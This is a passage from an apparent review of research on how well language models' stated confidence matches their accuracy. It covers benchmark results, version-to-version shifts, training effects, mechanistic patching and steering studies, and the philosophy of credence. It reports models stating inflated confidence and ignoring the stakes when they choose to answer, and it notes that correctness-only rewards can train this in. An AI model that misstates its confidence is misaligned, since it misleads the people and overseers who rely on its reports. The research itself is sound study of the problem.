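Alur and colleagues found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%. A model might give 60% to an event with a true probability of about 85%, or 95% to an outcome that is certain, leaving room for surprises. The researchers suspect the cause is training on human feedback, which may reward cautious answers, but the examples don't establish this.

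Their remedy, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. When b is zero, any a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%. For example, a = 2 squares the odds, so a forecast of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4). Turning 60% into 85% would take an a of about 4.3, which would also turn 75% into 99%, so the 60%-to-85% example probably describes unusually underconfident forecasts.

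The correction comes after the system combines its agents' forecasts, so it may also be fixing a side effect of combining them. If several calibrated forecasters hold different evidence, their average is usually closer to 50% than all the evidence together would justify. So the need to move the final forecast away from 50% does not prove that each model was too cautious on its own.

Other studies disagree about how general the caution is. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 Metaculus questions and found them reasonably well calibrated. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) found that four Claude models made similar, hedged forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. But the Claude models saw only the question and had no access to news. A forecaster with so little information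 should stay near the base rate, so this hedging may be good calibration. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market.

The claim that models are overconfident when they answer questions and too cautious when they forecast is therefore too simple, and the results of Cash and colleagues support only the first part. ChatGPT was clearly overconfident on trivia, but it was well calibrated on football and not too cautious on either forecasting task. The form of the question may explain some of the difference. A trivia rating concerns an answer that the model has just produced, while a forecast usually concerns an event that someone else has described. Both people and models tend to be less sure of claims that are not their own.

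A general verdict would also lead to bad corrections. Squaring the odds would help a model whose 60% forecasts come true 85% of the time. But the same correction would raise 90% confidence in trivia answers to 99%. If 75% of those answers are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy would grow from 15 points to 24.

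## Does 90% from one model mean the same as 90% from another?

A correction that suits one model can be wrong for another. A good way to compare models' stated confidence is to vary the difficulty of a task they do equally well. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan in advance.

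### Guessing an age at death

The LifeEval task describes a person only by sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age, provide the true chance for each guess.

One sample item concerns an American man who has reached 25, with a margin of five years. Suppose a model guesses 78 and states 35%. The guess counts as right if the man dies at any age from 73 to 83. For each of these ages, we multiply the chance that a 25-year-old man lives to that age, S_i, by the chance that he then dies at that age, q_i, and add up the results:

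true chance = Σ S_i × q_i, for i = 73 to 83

The sum equals the share of such men who reach 73 minus the share who reach 84. If those shares were 66% and 36%, for example, the true chance would be 30%, and the model's 35% would be five points too high. Luck doesn't affect the results because each guess is scored against the true chance rather than one person's age at death.

Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the 11 models came close, with average accuracy between 53.0% and 54.5%, but their average stated confidence ranged from 50% to 80%.

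| Model | Type | True chance | Stated confidence | Hard-easy slope | Multiples of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.18 | 90% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.19 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 | 99% |
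| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.94 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 | 100% |

Differences in skill can't explain this spread. Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 made almost equally good guesses, but Haiku's stated confidence was 30 points higher.

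### When confidence ignores difficulty

The hard-easy slope in the table shows how many points overconfidence rises for each point of difficulty. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 100% minus the chance that the best possible guess is right. A model whose confidence fell as much as its accuracy would have a slope of 0. A model that stated the same confidence for every question would have a slope of about 1, because only its accuracy would fall as difficulty rose.

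The slopes and averages together let us roughly estimate the confidence each model states. When the best possible guess has a 10% chance of being right, DeepSeek-R1 states about 13%, GPT-4o about 40% and Claude Haiku 3 about 80%. When the best guess has a 92% chance, R1 states about 90%, GPT-4o about 75% and Haiku about 80%. Haiku is far more confident than R1 on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points from Haiku's confidence would not make the two agree.

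Taken together, the models show the hard-easy effect seen in people. They were overconfident with a margin of one year, stating 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%, and underconfident with a margin of 20 years, stating 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. The slope is roughly one minus the sensitivity to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained participants would therefore have a slope of about 0.63, close to GPT-4o's, although the tasks are very different.

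Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to noise in confidence, as Erev, Wallsten and Budescu did for people. This explanation is less convincing for the models with slopes near 1, because LifeEval questions state the margin, and a one-year margin is obviously harder than a 20-year one. A model that states about 80% for both seems to be repeating a habitual number.

Most questions are less obviously easy or hard than LifeEval's. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of each problem on a graduate economics exam. They could pick out the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded. A slope measured on LifeEval may therefore make a model that responds well to visible difficulty look better than it would elsewhere.

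### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had an average slope of 0.17 in LifeEval, compared with 0.73 for chat models. Their ECE was 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true chance averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

The first problem with reading this as an effect of reasoning is that some models may have recalled the life tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' explanations for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from GPT-o3, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. Recalling the tables is a good way to get the odds, but it won't help on subjects that have no such tables. When only the 36 GPT-o3 replies without any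 sign of the tables were counted, the model's slope rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692 such replies and its slope stayed at 0.18, so a model can do well here without reciting the tables.

The other problem is that the study's "reasoning" and "chat" labels may not match how the models answered. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, the two Claude Sonnet models got 42% and 45% right, while the other three reasoning models got at least 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, got 97%. The Claude models probably answered without their optional long reasoning, while Gemini Flash probably used its own. If so, long reasoning is not necessary for a low slope, since both Claude models had a low slope without it.

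Comparisons within a single model leave fewer other differences that could explain the result. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on and off, was significantly better calibrated with it on. Chat models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning itself improves calibration, whatever training the model has had.

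Once a model does some reasoning, more does not clearly improve its calibration. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The ECE was 7.8 points at low effort, 6.7 at the standard level and 7.6 at high effort, but it also varied by one to three points between runs. The Brier score was worst at low effort and about equal at the other two levels. Changing the effort level still changes how the model produces its stated confidence, so a calibration record collected at one level needs checking at another.

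### From one version to the next

*ConfidenceBench* tested 15 models, including several generations of the same families. Some questions required spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic or recall of particular words in books. Others asked for facts that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

| Model | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
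| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 12.4 points | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 14.1 points | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6.9 points | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 16.9 points | 0.251 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 11.0 points | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 9.6 points | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 19.8 points | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 8.6 points | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 18.8 points | 0.227 |
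| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34.4 points | 0.367 |

Newer versions mostly did better, but accuracy and calibration did not always improve together. Accuracy rose by seven points from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 with no improvement in ECE, which then halved from 4.5 to 4.6 while accuracy hardly changed. Someone who switched from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.1 Flash-Lite because it was newer would have got much less reliable confidence figures, though Flash-Lite is also a cheaper kind of model, so version is not the only difference. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 5.3 points and a Brier score of 0.105, about as good as the best models, but one person is a weak baseline.

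The jump in stated confidence from one model to the next can be much larger on a particular task. In another part of their study, Michael and colleagues showed models ready-made answers, 52% of them true, and asked how likely each was to be right. Average stated confidence was 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 96% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.

Models can also differ in whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers about happiness to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. GPT-4o got 25% of the matches right and stated 86% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company about two years later, got 63% right and stated 64%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points, with 94% right and 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 got 23% right and stated 88%. Lee used only three texts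 and chose them because they defy stereotypes (the teenager wrote the most formal answer), so we can infer little about other tasks from the size of these gaps. But the models all saw the same texts, and their average confidence was more useful for identifying the model than for judging whether its answer was right.

*ConfidenceBench* also found underconfidence in a strong recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, which stated too little confidence in all four categories. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, suggests a possible reason. In a quick experiment in December 2026, current models could name their family but not their version, and recent ones underestimated their own general abilities. Variengien suspects that models base their view of themselves largely on descriptions of older models in their training text. If so, a new model might be more accurate than its predecessors but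 state the same confidence they did. Nobody has yet shown that this affects confidence in single answers.

### Other subjects, other languages

A single model's stated confidence can also mean different things in different subjects. In the study by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 81% confidence on the law school logic problems but got only 42% right. On reading questions from a college admission test, it averaged 84% confidence and got 98% right. GPT-4o was 50 points overconfident on the logic problems and 14 points underconfident on the reading questions.

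The widest spread in calibration error among recent models comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scale Labs' leaderboard for it lists more than 50 models, with errors from 20 to 89 points. The error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count more than in the ECE. Two models had almost the same accuracy, about 46.5%, but one had an error of 20 and the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had an error of 51. That is close to the error of about 54 that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed to be certain. GPT-5.4 Pro, with 44% right, had an error of 38.

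Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 shared the best Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. Gemini's ECE there was under 9 points, while Claude's calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 46. The different formulas explain some of this difference, but the questions probably matter more. The exam's organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions that lead models to make confident mistakes. Some official answers may also be wrong. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that gave the true answer to such a question would look overconfident.

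Even after a model is trained to state its confidence, what that confidence tracks still depends on the subject. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. The predictions tracked how often the model was right on questions similar to the training data, but in other fields they tracked how consistently it chose the same answer. A model that always makes the same mistake outside its training field will therefore be confident and wrong.

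The evidence on whether calibration varies by language is mixed. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites research from 2022 and 2024 that found worse calibration outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that the calibration of stated confidence still differed widely between languages on a set of mathematics problems. But in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), translating benchmark questions into Marathi, an underrepresented Indian language, changed calibration only a little, including for GPT-5.4. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, though one language is not enough to establish that.

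The language of the instructions can affect a model's confidence separately from the language of the question. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) measured the probability models assigned to an answer being true, using token probabilities rather than stated confidence. One correct French answer received a probability of 1.00 when the instructions were in English or French, but less than 0.001 when they were in Chinese or Hindi. Such cases were not visible in the averages, where expected calibration error (ECE) differed by at most 4 points between instruction languages.

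### How training moves the numbers

Most developers train chat models partly on human preferences: people compare replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models trained this way could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) adds that these models were still overconfident when simply asked for a number. In 2025, Leng and colleagues found that preference training can make stated overconfidence worse, according to *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026).

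These findings are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with another signal from trained models, while Leng and colleagues studied how the training affects stated confidence. Training can make stated confidence more inflated even if it remains the better of the two signals.

Michael and colleagues suggest that people prefer replies that sound sure, so preference training rewards high confidence. Their study can't test this, because it didn't compare models before and after training. Preference training may also affect which numbers a model gives most often. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) cites evidence that preference-trained models rate things 7 out of 10 more often than the untuned models they come from.

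Rewarding right answers can also make a model overconfident, even if no human preference for confidence is involved. If a model gets a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states, then claiming 100% never lowers its score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small models with several reward schemes and found the most overconfidence under this one. Rewards based on the Brier score produced good calibration in the same starting model. Two developers could therefore build equally accurate models whose "90%" means different things because they used different rewards. Reasoning models have still shown good calibration, perhaps because working through a question helps more than such rewards hurt.

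Models differ in how often they round, but rounding has far too small an effect to explain Haiku's excess of 27 points. In LifeEval, the chat models gave multiples of five 91% of the time, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. A precise-looking figure such as 83% is also no sign of good calibration. Claude Sonnet 4 used multiples of five for 99% of its reports and had an ECE of only 6.3 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used them for 49% and had an ECE of 9.8.

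### What an update does to a threshold

Suppose a company lets a model act on its own whenever its stated confidence is above 90%, and passes everything else to a person. Such a threshold usually reflects how much a right action gains and a wrong one loses. If a right action gains 1 unit and a wrong one loses 9, acting at a 90% chance of being right breaks even, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. Now suppose the developer updates the model without notice, and answers above the threshold are right only 80% of the time. With the same threshold, each action now loses 1 unit on average, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

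Cacioli's experiment shows how far one round of training can shift such a rule. The small model Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions and got 57% right, but it stated close to the maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. Cacioli then trained it to state confidence that reflected how many of ten answers it gave to the same question were right. In an exploratory version of the experiment, the trained model stated 95% for 498 answers and 5% for nearly all the rest. A system that acted on every answer with at least 90% confidence would have acted on at least 977 of the original model's answers, and over 40% of those would have been wrong. It would have acted on 498 of the trained model's answers, with 23% wrong. The trained model's overall accuracy fell to 50%, so someone who tracked only accuracy would have thought the training simply made the model worse.

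A company that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would have sent nearly everything to people, even though the new model was right more than twice as often. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence on Lee's task averaged 62%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, so it would rarely have passed the threshold.

Both changes would show up quickly in the number of actions, which a company can count without knowing which answers were right. An update is harder to notice if it lowers accuracy among answers above the threshold without changing that number. The company would have to check about a hundred of those answers to be fairly sure that a drop from 90% to 80% wasn't bad luck, and it would need to check a new set after every update.

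## What produces the number inside a model?

Checking a hundred answers can show how often a model is right when it states 90% confidence, but not what led it to state that number. To tell whether a model's stated confidence has the same role as a person's, researchers have to look at what produces it and what it affects.

People seem to base their confidence on several cues. Steyvers and Peters cite a 2012 theory by the psychologist Asher Koriat that people feel sure when the possible answers that come to mind agree. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, mentions another cue, fluency, or how easily an answer comes. Confidence then affects behaviour. People who feel unsure tend to change their minds or look for more information, and rats wait longer for a reward when they are surer of their choice.

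Researchers disagree about how directly confidence reflects the evidence. On a first-order account, confidence is the strength of the evidence that produced the answer. On a second-order account, people evaluate the answer separately, which would explain how someone can realise at once that they have pressed the wrong button. For a language model, a first-order account implies that stated confidence is a readout of token confidence. Three 2026 studies led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind provide evidence on whether this is true.

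### Confidence forms before anyone asks for it

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through a series of layers. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, and the activations at the last token determine what the model writes next.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used this one-way flow to find out when Google's Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence. The model received a trivia question, its own answer, a line break, instructions to rate the answer, and a final colon where the rating would go. If confidence forms along with the answer, the model's internal state at the line break should already contain it, before the model reads the instructions. If the model works out its confidence only on request, that information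 should appear only later.

In their activation patching test, the researchers first replaced the model's representation of the answer with an average from other questions. Confidence dropped to the lowest category, even for answers that the model had rated highly. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, most strongly around layer 25, while restoring the next token recovered almost none. Restoring the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. This is expected, because the colon's late activations turn directly into the rating. The order of the two recoveries is more informative, because it suggests that confidence reaches the line break first and the colon later.

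The line break might hold only information about the answer, from which the model computes its confidence later. To check this, the researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The confidence rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. Copying between questions with similar confidence had less effect.

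The researchers then traced the route by blocking attention between tokens. Attention is the step in which one token's activations draw on another's, so blocking it shows whether information passes directly between them. When the colon could not draw on the question or the answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control condition. The rating therefore did not come from a fresh assessment of the answer at the colon. When the colon could not draw on the line break, about 21% of ratings changed. When the line break could not draw on the answer, about 20% changed, and this effect occurred in earlier layers.

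The 21% comes from a shortened prompt, and even there roughly four ratings in five stayed the same. In the full prompt, blocking the same link had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or more tokens in between passed the information along. Storage at the line break is probably one of several routes. The researchers allow for others but consider this the main one.

The stored signal also contains more than token confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. This comparison somewhat favours the activations, because thousands of numbers can carry more information than six. But interfering with the token just before the answer, whose activations produce the answer's first word, left stated confidence unchanged, which also suggests that the signal is more than token confidence.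 These results fit a second-order account and count against Steyvers and Peters's suggestion that models may not evaluate their own answers unless prompted. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

### Does confidence decide whether a model answers?

A stored signal functions as confidence only if it also affects what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 four-choice questions. GPT-4o first answered all of them and got 63.7% right. When the researchers then added an option to abstain and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token confidence from the first round was a much better predictor of which questions it would skip than question difficulty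 was.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This evidence is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers built the direction from the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when that margin was negative. Steering that increases the margin will therefore reduce abstention whether or not the margin measures confidence. The same problem affects their estimate that confidence mediated about two thirds of the effect, because they measured confidence partly by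 the probability of abstaining.

The steering did not test stated confidence either. It targeted the last token before the answer, where interference had no effect on Gemma's stated confidence in the trivia experiments. The study used stated confidence only to predict abstention. It helped to do so in all four models analysed, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence, although it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token confidence did. The researchers left out a fifth model, from the Llama family, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

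In the last phase, models had to rate their confidence silently and abstain if it fell below a threshold T, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when T rose above its confidence C. GPT-4o's switching point was roughly

T = 1.80 × C − 97.6

At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o would usually abstain when told to answer if it was more than 60% sure. Gemma instead abstained too rarely. With the original prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers chose a better prompt from 20 paraphrases.

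Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models hardly respond to the cost of a mistake. Their bet resembled the one that Ghosh and colleagues offered, with one point for a right answer, but the penalty for a wrong one, λ, varied. A model with confidence c can expect c − (1 − c)λ points from answering, which is positive only if

c > λ / (1 + λ)

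A model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% confident when the penalty is 1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. But the models answered almost every question, even at the highest penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated 67% confidence on average. With penalties of 10 or more, its decision to answer or abstain was the best one given its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

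Both results can be true, because a model may be more likely to skip the answers it is less sure of, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues mainly show, and still set its cutoff without regard to the stakes, as Wang and colleagues mainly show. A plain warning to be careful may also move the cutoff more than a table of points does, though the two studies used different models and questions.

### Standing by an answer and being right

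If confidence helps control a model's behaviour, it may predict the model's decisions better than it predicts whether its answers are right. Kumaran tested this in two stages. First, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran could then use the same rating to predict both whether the answer was right and whether the model chose to give it.

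In four models without long reasoning, confidence ratings on a scale of ten verbal labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted the later decision better, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher (a median difference of 0.13). Token confidence predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and it predicted the decision about equally well (a median difference of 0.02). When Kumaran added four reasoning models, other rating formats and a more neutral prompt, stated confidence still predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average.

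An honest estimate of correctness could produce the same gap. Model A in the opening medical example is perfectly calibrated, states either 90% or 60%, and has an AUROC of 0.70 for correctness. If it withheld every diagnosis it rated at 60%, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The resulting gap would be 0.30, larger than any Kumaran found in the models without long reasoning.

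Kumaran tries to rule out this rival explanation, using token confidence as a stand-in for the model's evidence. The method removes the part of stated confidence that token confidence can predict and examines the remainder. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict neither the decision nor correctness. In the results, it predicted the decision but not correctness. The table gives median AUROCs for the two remainders and a result from inside one model.

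| Signal | Later decision | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part that token confidence predicts | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token confidence, without the part that stated confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4's activations just after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

But noise can predict decisions if the model acts on it. Suppose the evidence supports two answers equally, at 70%, but random error leads a model to put one at 80% and the other at 60%. The model gives only answers it puts above 75%. Subtracting the shared 70% leaves errors of +10 and −10 points, which perfectly predict which answer the model will withhold but are unrelated to which is right. Kumaran found this pattern, and a model that acts on its own mistaken estimates could produce it without a separate signal of commitment. The analysis does count against the narrower explanation that the errors arise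 only when the model puts its confidence into words.

Kumaran got the result from inside Gemma 4 31B by training simple classifiers on its activations just after an answer, before any mention of abstaining. The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that a model's activations may contain nearly everything that determines its decision, but can reveal correctness only as far as the model knows the answer. Kumaran's steering experiment is more informative. It used a direction specific to stated confidence, with the part shared with token confidence removed. Steering Gemma 4 along this direction towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This supports a common cause for a model's stated confidence and its later choices better than the earlier steering did.

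### Components that push the number up

Part of the confidence number a model gives may not be an assessment of the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues looked for the source of inflated confidence in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the right one and compared the activations. For this search, they used only cases in which the model gave high confidence to its wrong answer and much lower confidence to the right one.

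The researchers then found that fewer than 0.6% of the connections inside the models accounted for most of the difference. Removing these connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

Adjusting these components while the model rated its answer greatly improved calibration. On one set of factual questions, Llama's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020. But a slightly weaker adjustment, which left the ECE at 0.063, gave a better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161 for the stronger one). The stronger adjustment therefore almost certainly made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. It may have pushed many of the ratings towards the same low value.

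These results could fit the evidence from Gemma if a model forms and stores an assessment of its answer, then converts it into a number that is too high. Nobody has yet traced both the assessment and the conversion in the same model.

### Is token confidence the true value?

If stated confidence is a distorted version of some other quantity, token confidence is an obvious candidate. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 models and found only a weak relationship across questions, with an average correlation of 0.135. This is partly because models trained to follow instructions often give high values on both measures, which leaves little variation to compare.

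Zhang and colleagues don't treat token probabilities as the truth, because these are often badly calibrated themselves. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues had to correct GPT-4o's token probabilities heavily before using them. For a question with two plausible answers, that correction would turn a raw 99% into about 75%.

A more basic problem is that an answer has no single token confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its marking fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they measured its token probabilities. For an answer of n tokens, their score was the geometric mean of the probabilities:

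token score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If "Mount" has a probability of 0.5 and "Everest" then has 0.98, the score is √0.49, or 0.70.

The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, raising the token score's AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 in both contexts, so it outperformed the token score only after the bare question. Changing the context clearly reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

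Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, raised the token score's AUROC to about 0.72. This is likely because token probabilities reflect choice of words as well as certainty. After a bare question, a model might begin with "The highest mountain is", so "Mount" is an improbable first word whatever the model's certainty about the answer. Asking for a short answer rules out most such openings.

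Kim and Kang conclude that no context gives a neutral baseline. Token confidence for the same answers averaged 15% in one context and 73% in another, so it cannot be the true value that stated confidence should match. It can still be useful, and in the prompt that produced the answers, it ranked them better than stated confidence did.

Keeling and Street give a reason to expect this trouble. Token probabilities belong to words, while a degree of belief concerns a claim. A model can agree with a claim by writing "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so one would at least have to add up their probabilities. But if "yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, no obvious rule combines them into one degree of belief. The probabilities also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. If one of two possible answers has a probability of 88% at temperature 1,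 it has 73% at temperature 2 and 98% at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is the least arbitrary choice because training typically uses it.

Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave models different correct names for the same thing, and the models were 11 points more confident in the standard name, which was also closer to how they answered, than in an alternative. They were only about 6 points more confident in a right answer than in a plausible wrong answer from another model. Familiar wording may therefore affect models somewhat as fluency affects people, though the experiment did not test this directly.

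### Does a report need a belief behind it?

On one view, a confidence report needs no inner state behind it. When a computer forecasts a 70% chance of rain, we check whether its forecasts are calibrated, not whether it believes them. Keeling and Street describe an engineering version of this view, in which models should produce calibrated numbers whether or not those numbers reflect any credence (degree of belief).

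On this view, the finding that models ignore their own confidence when choosing whether to answer matters little, because a separate program can apply the cutoff. When Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini's stated confidence, its average score on Humanity's Last Exam, adjusted for the size of the penalty, improved from −0.537 to −0.087. Kumaran's results matter here mainly because the AUROCs for correctness were low. This view is weaker for new kinds of question, where knowing what produces the number may be the best guide to whether a track record will carry over.

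The opposing view treats "I'm 90% sure" as a claim about the speaker. On this view, a person who says it without being 90% sure has misreported their state of mind, even if nine in ten of their answers are right. Keeling and Street point out that many researchers want models to be honest about their own confidence, which makes sense only if models have some. They do not argue that every useful report must accurately describe the speaker's state of mind.

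For someone who holds this view, the patching experiments are progress. In 2024, Keeling and Street objected that nobody had shown a mechanism by which a model's credences would reliably show up in its answers. The experiments found a candidate in Gemma, a state that forms with the answer, before any request for a rating, and affects the rating that follows. It is less clear whether this state is a degree of belief. Keeling and Street note that information about truth inside a model could belong to something more like a desire than a belief, and the readiness to stand by an answer that Kumaran describes might be a state of that sort. It might also be an ordinary belief that is often wrong, since Kumaran's analysis doesn't distinguish between the two.

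Some economists and philosophers avoid the question of inner states by defining credences through choices. An agent has a credence of 67% if it chooses as someone would who believed the claim to that degree and pursued their own goals consistently. GPT-5-mini seems to fail this test because it answers every time, even though answering at 67% confidence with a 100-point penalty loses about 32 points on average. But choices depend on goals as well as beliefs. If training has made answering matter far more to the model than imaginary points do, it could be 67% sure and still answer every time. We can't tell from its choices alone whether it lacks that credence or has different goals.

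The comparison with people is also incomplete because, as Kumaran notes, studies of human confidence typically have not tested whether people's ratings predict a later decision better than they predict correctness. Without such a test, we can't say that the gap found in models is a difference between models and people. People have bet money on wrong answers they felt certain about, so they may well show a similar gap.

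## Can different agents' confidence be translated to one scale?

Recalibration uses an agent's track record to translate its stated confidence, whether or not that confidence reflects a belief. It fits a curve to how often the agent's past answers were right at each level of confidence, then replaces each new report with the accuracy the curve gives for it. The doctor in the opening example was right in 75% of the diagnoses stated at 90%, so the doctor's next "90%" becomes 75%. If this works for every agent, the same translated number corresponds to the same accuracy for all of them, though they may still read the scale differently.

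### Fitting the curve

The simplest method, binning, replaces each stated confidence level with the share of answers the agent got right at that level. It assumes nothing about the shape of the curve relating confidence to accuracy, but it has no value for a level the agent has never used, and the values for neighbouring levels can differ erratically by chance.

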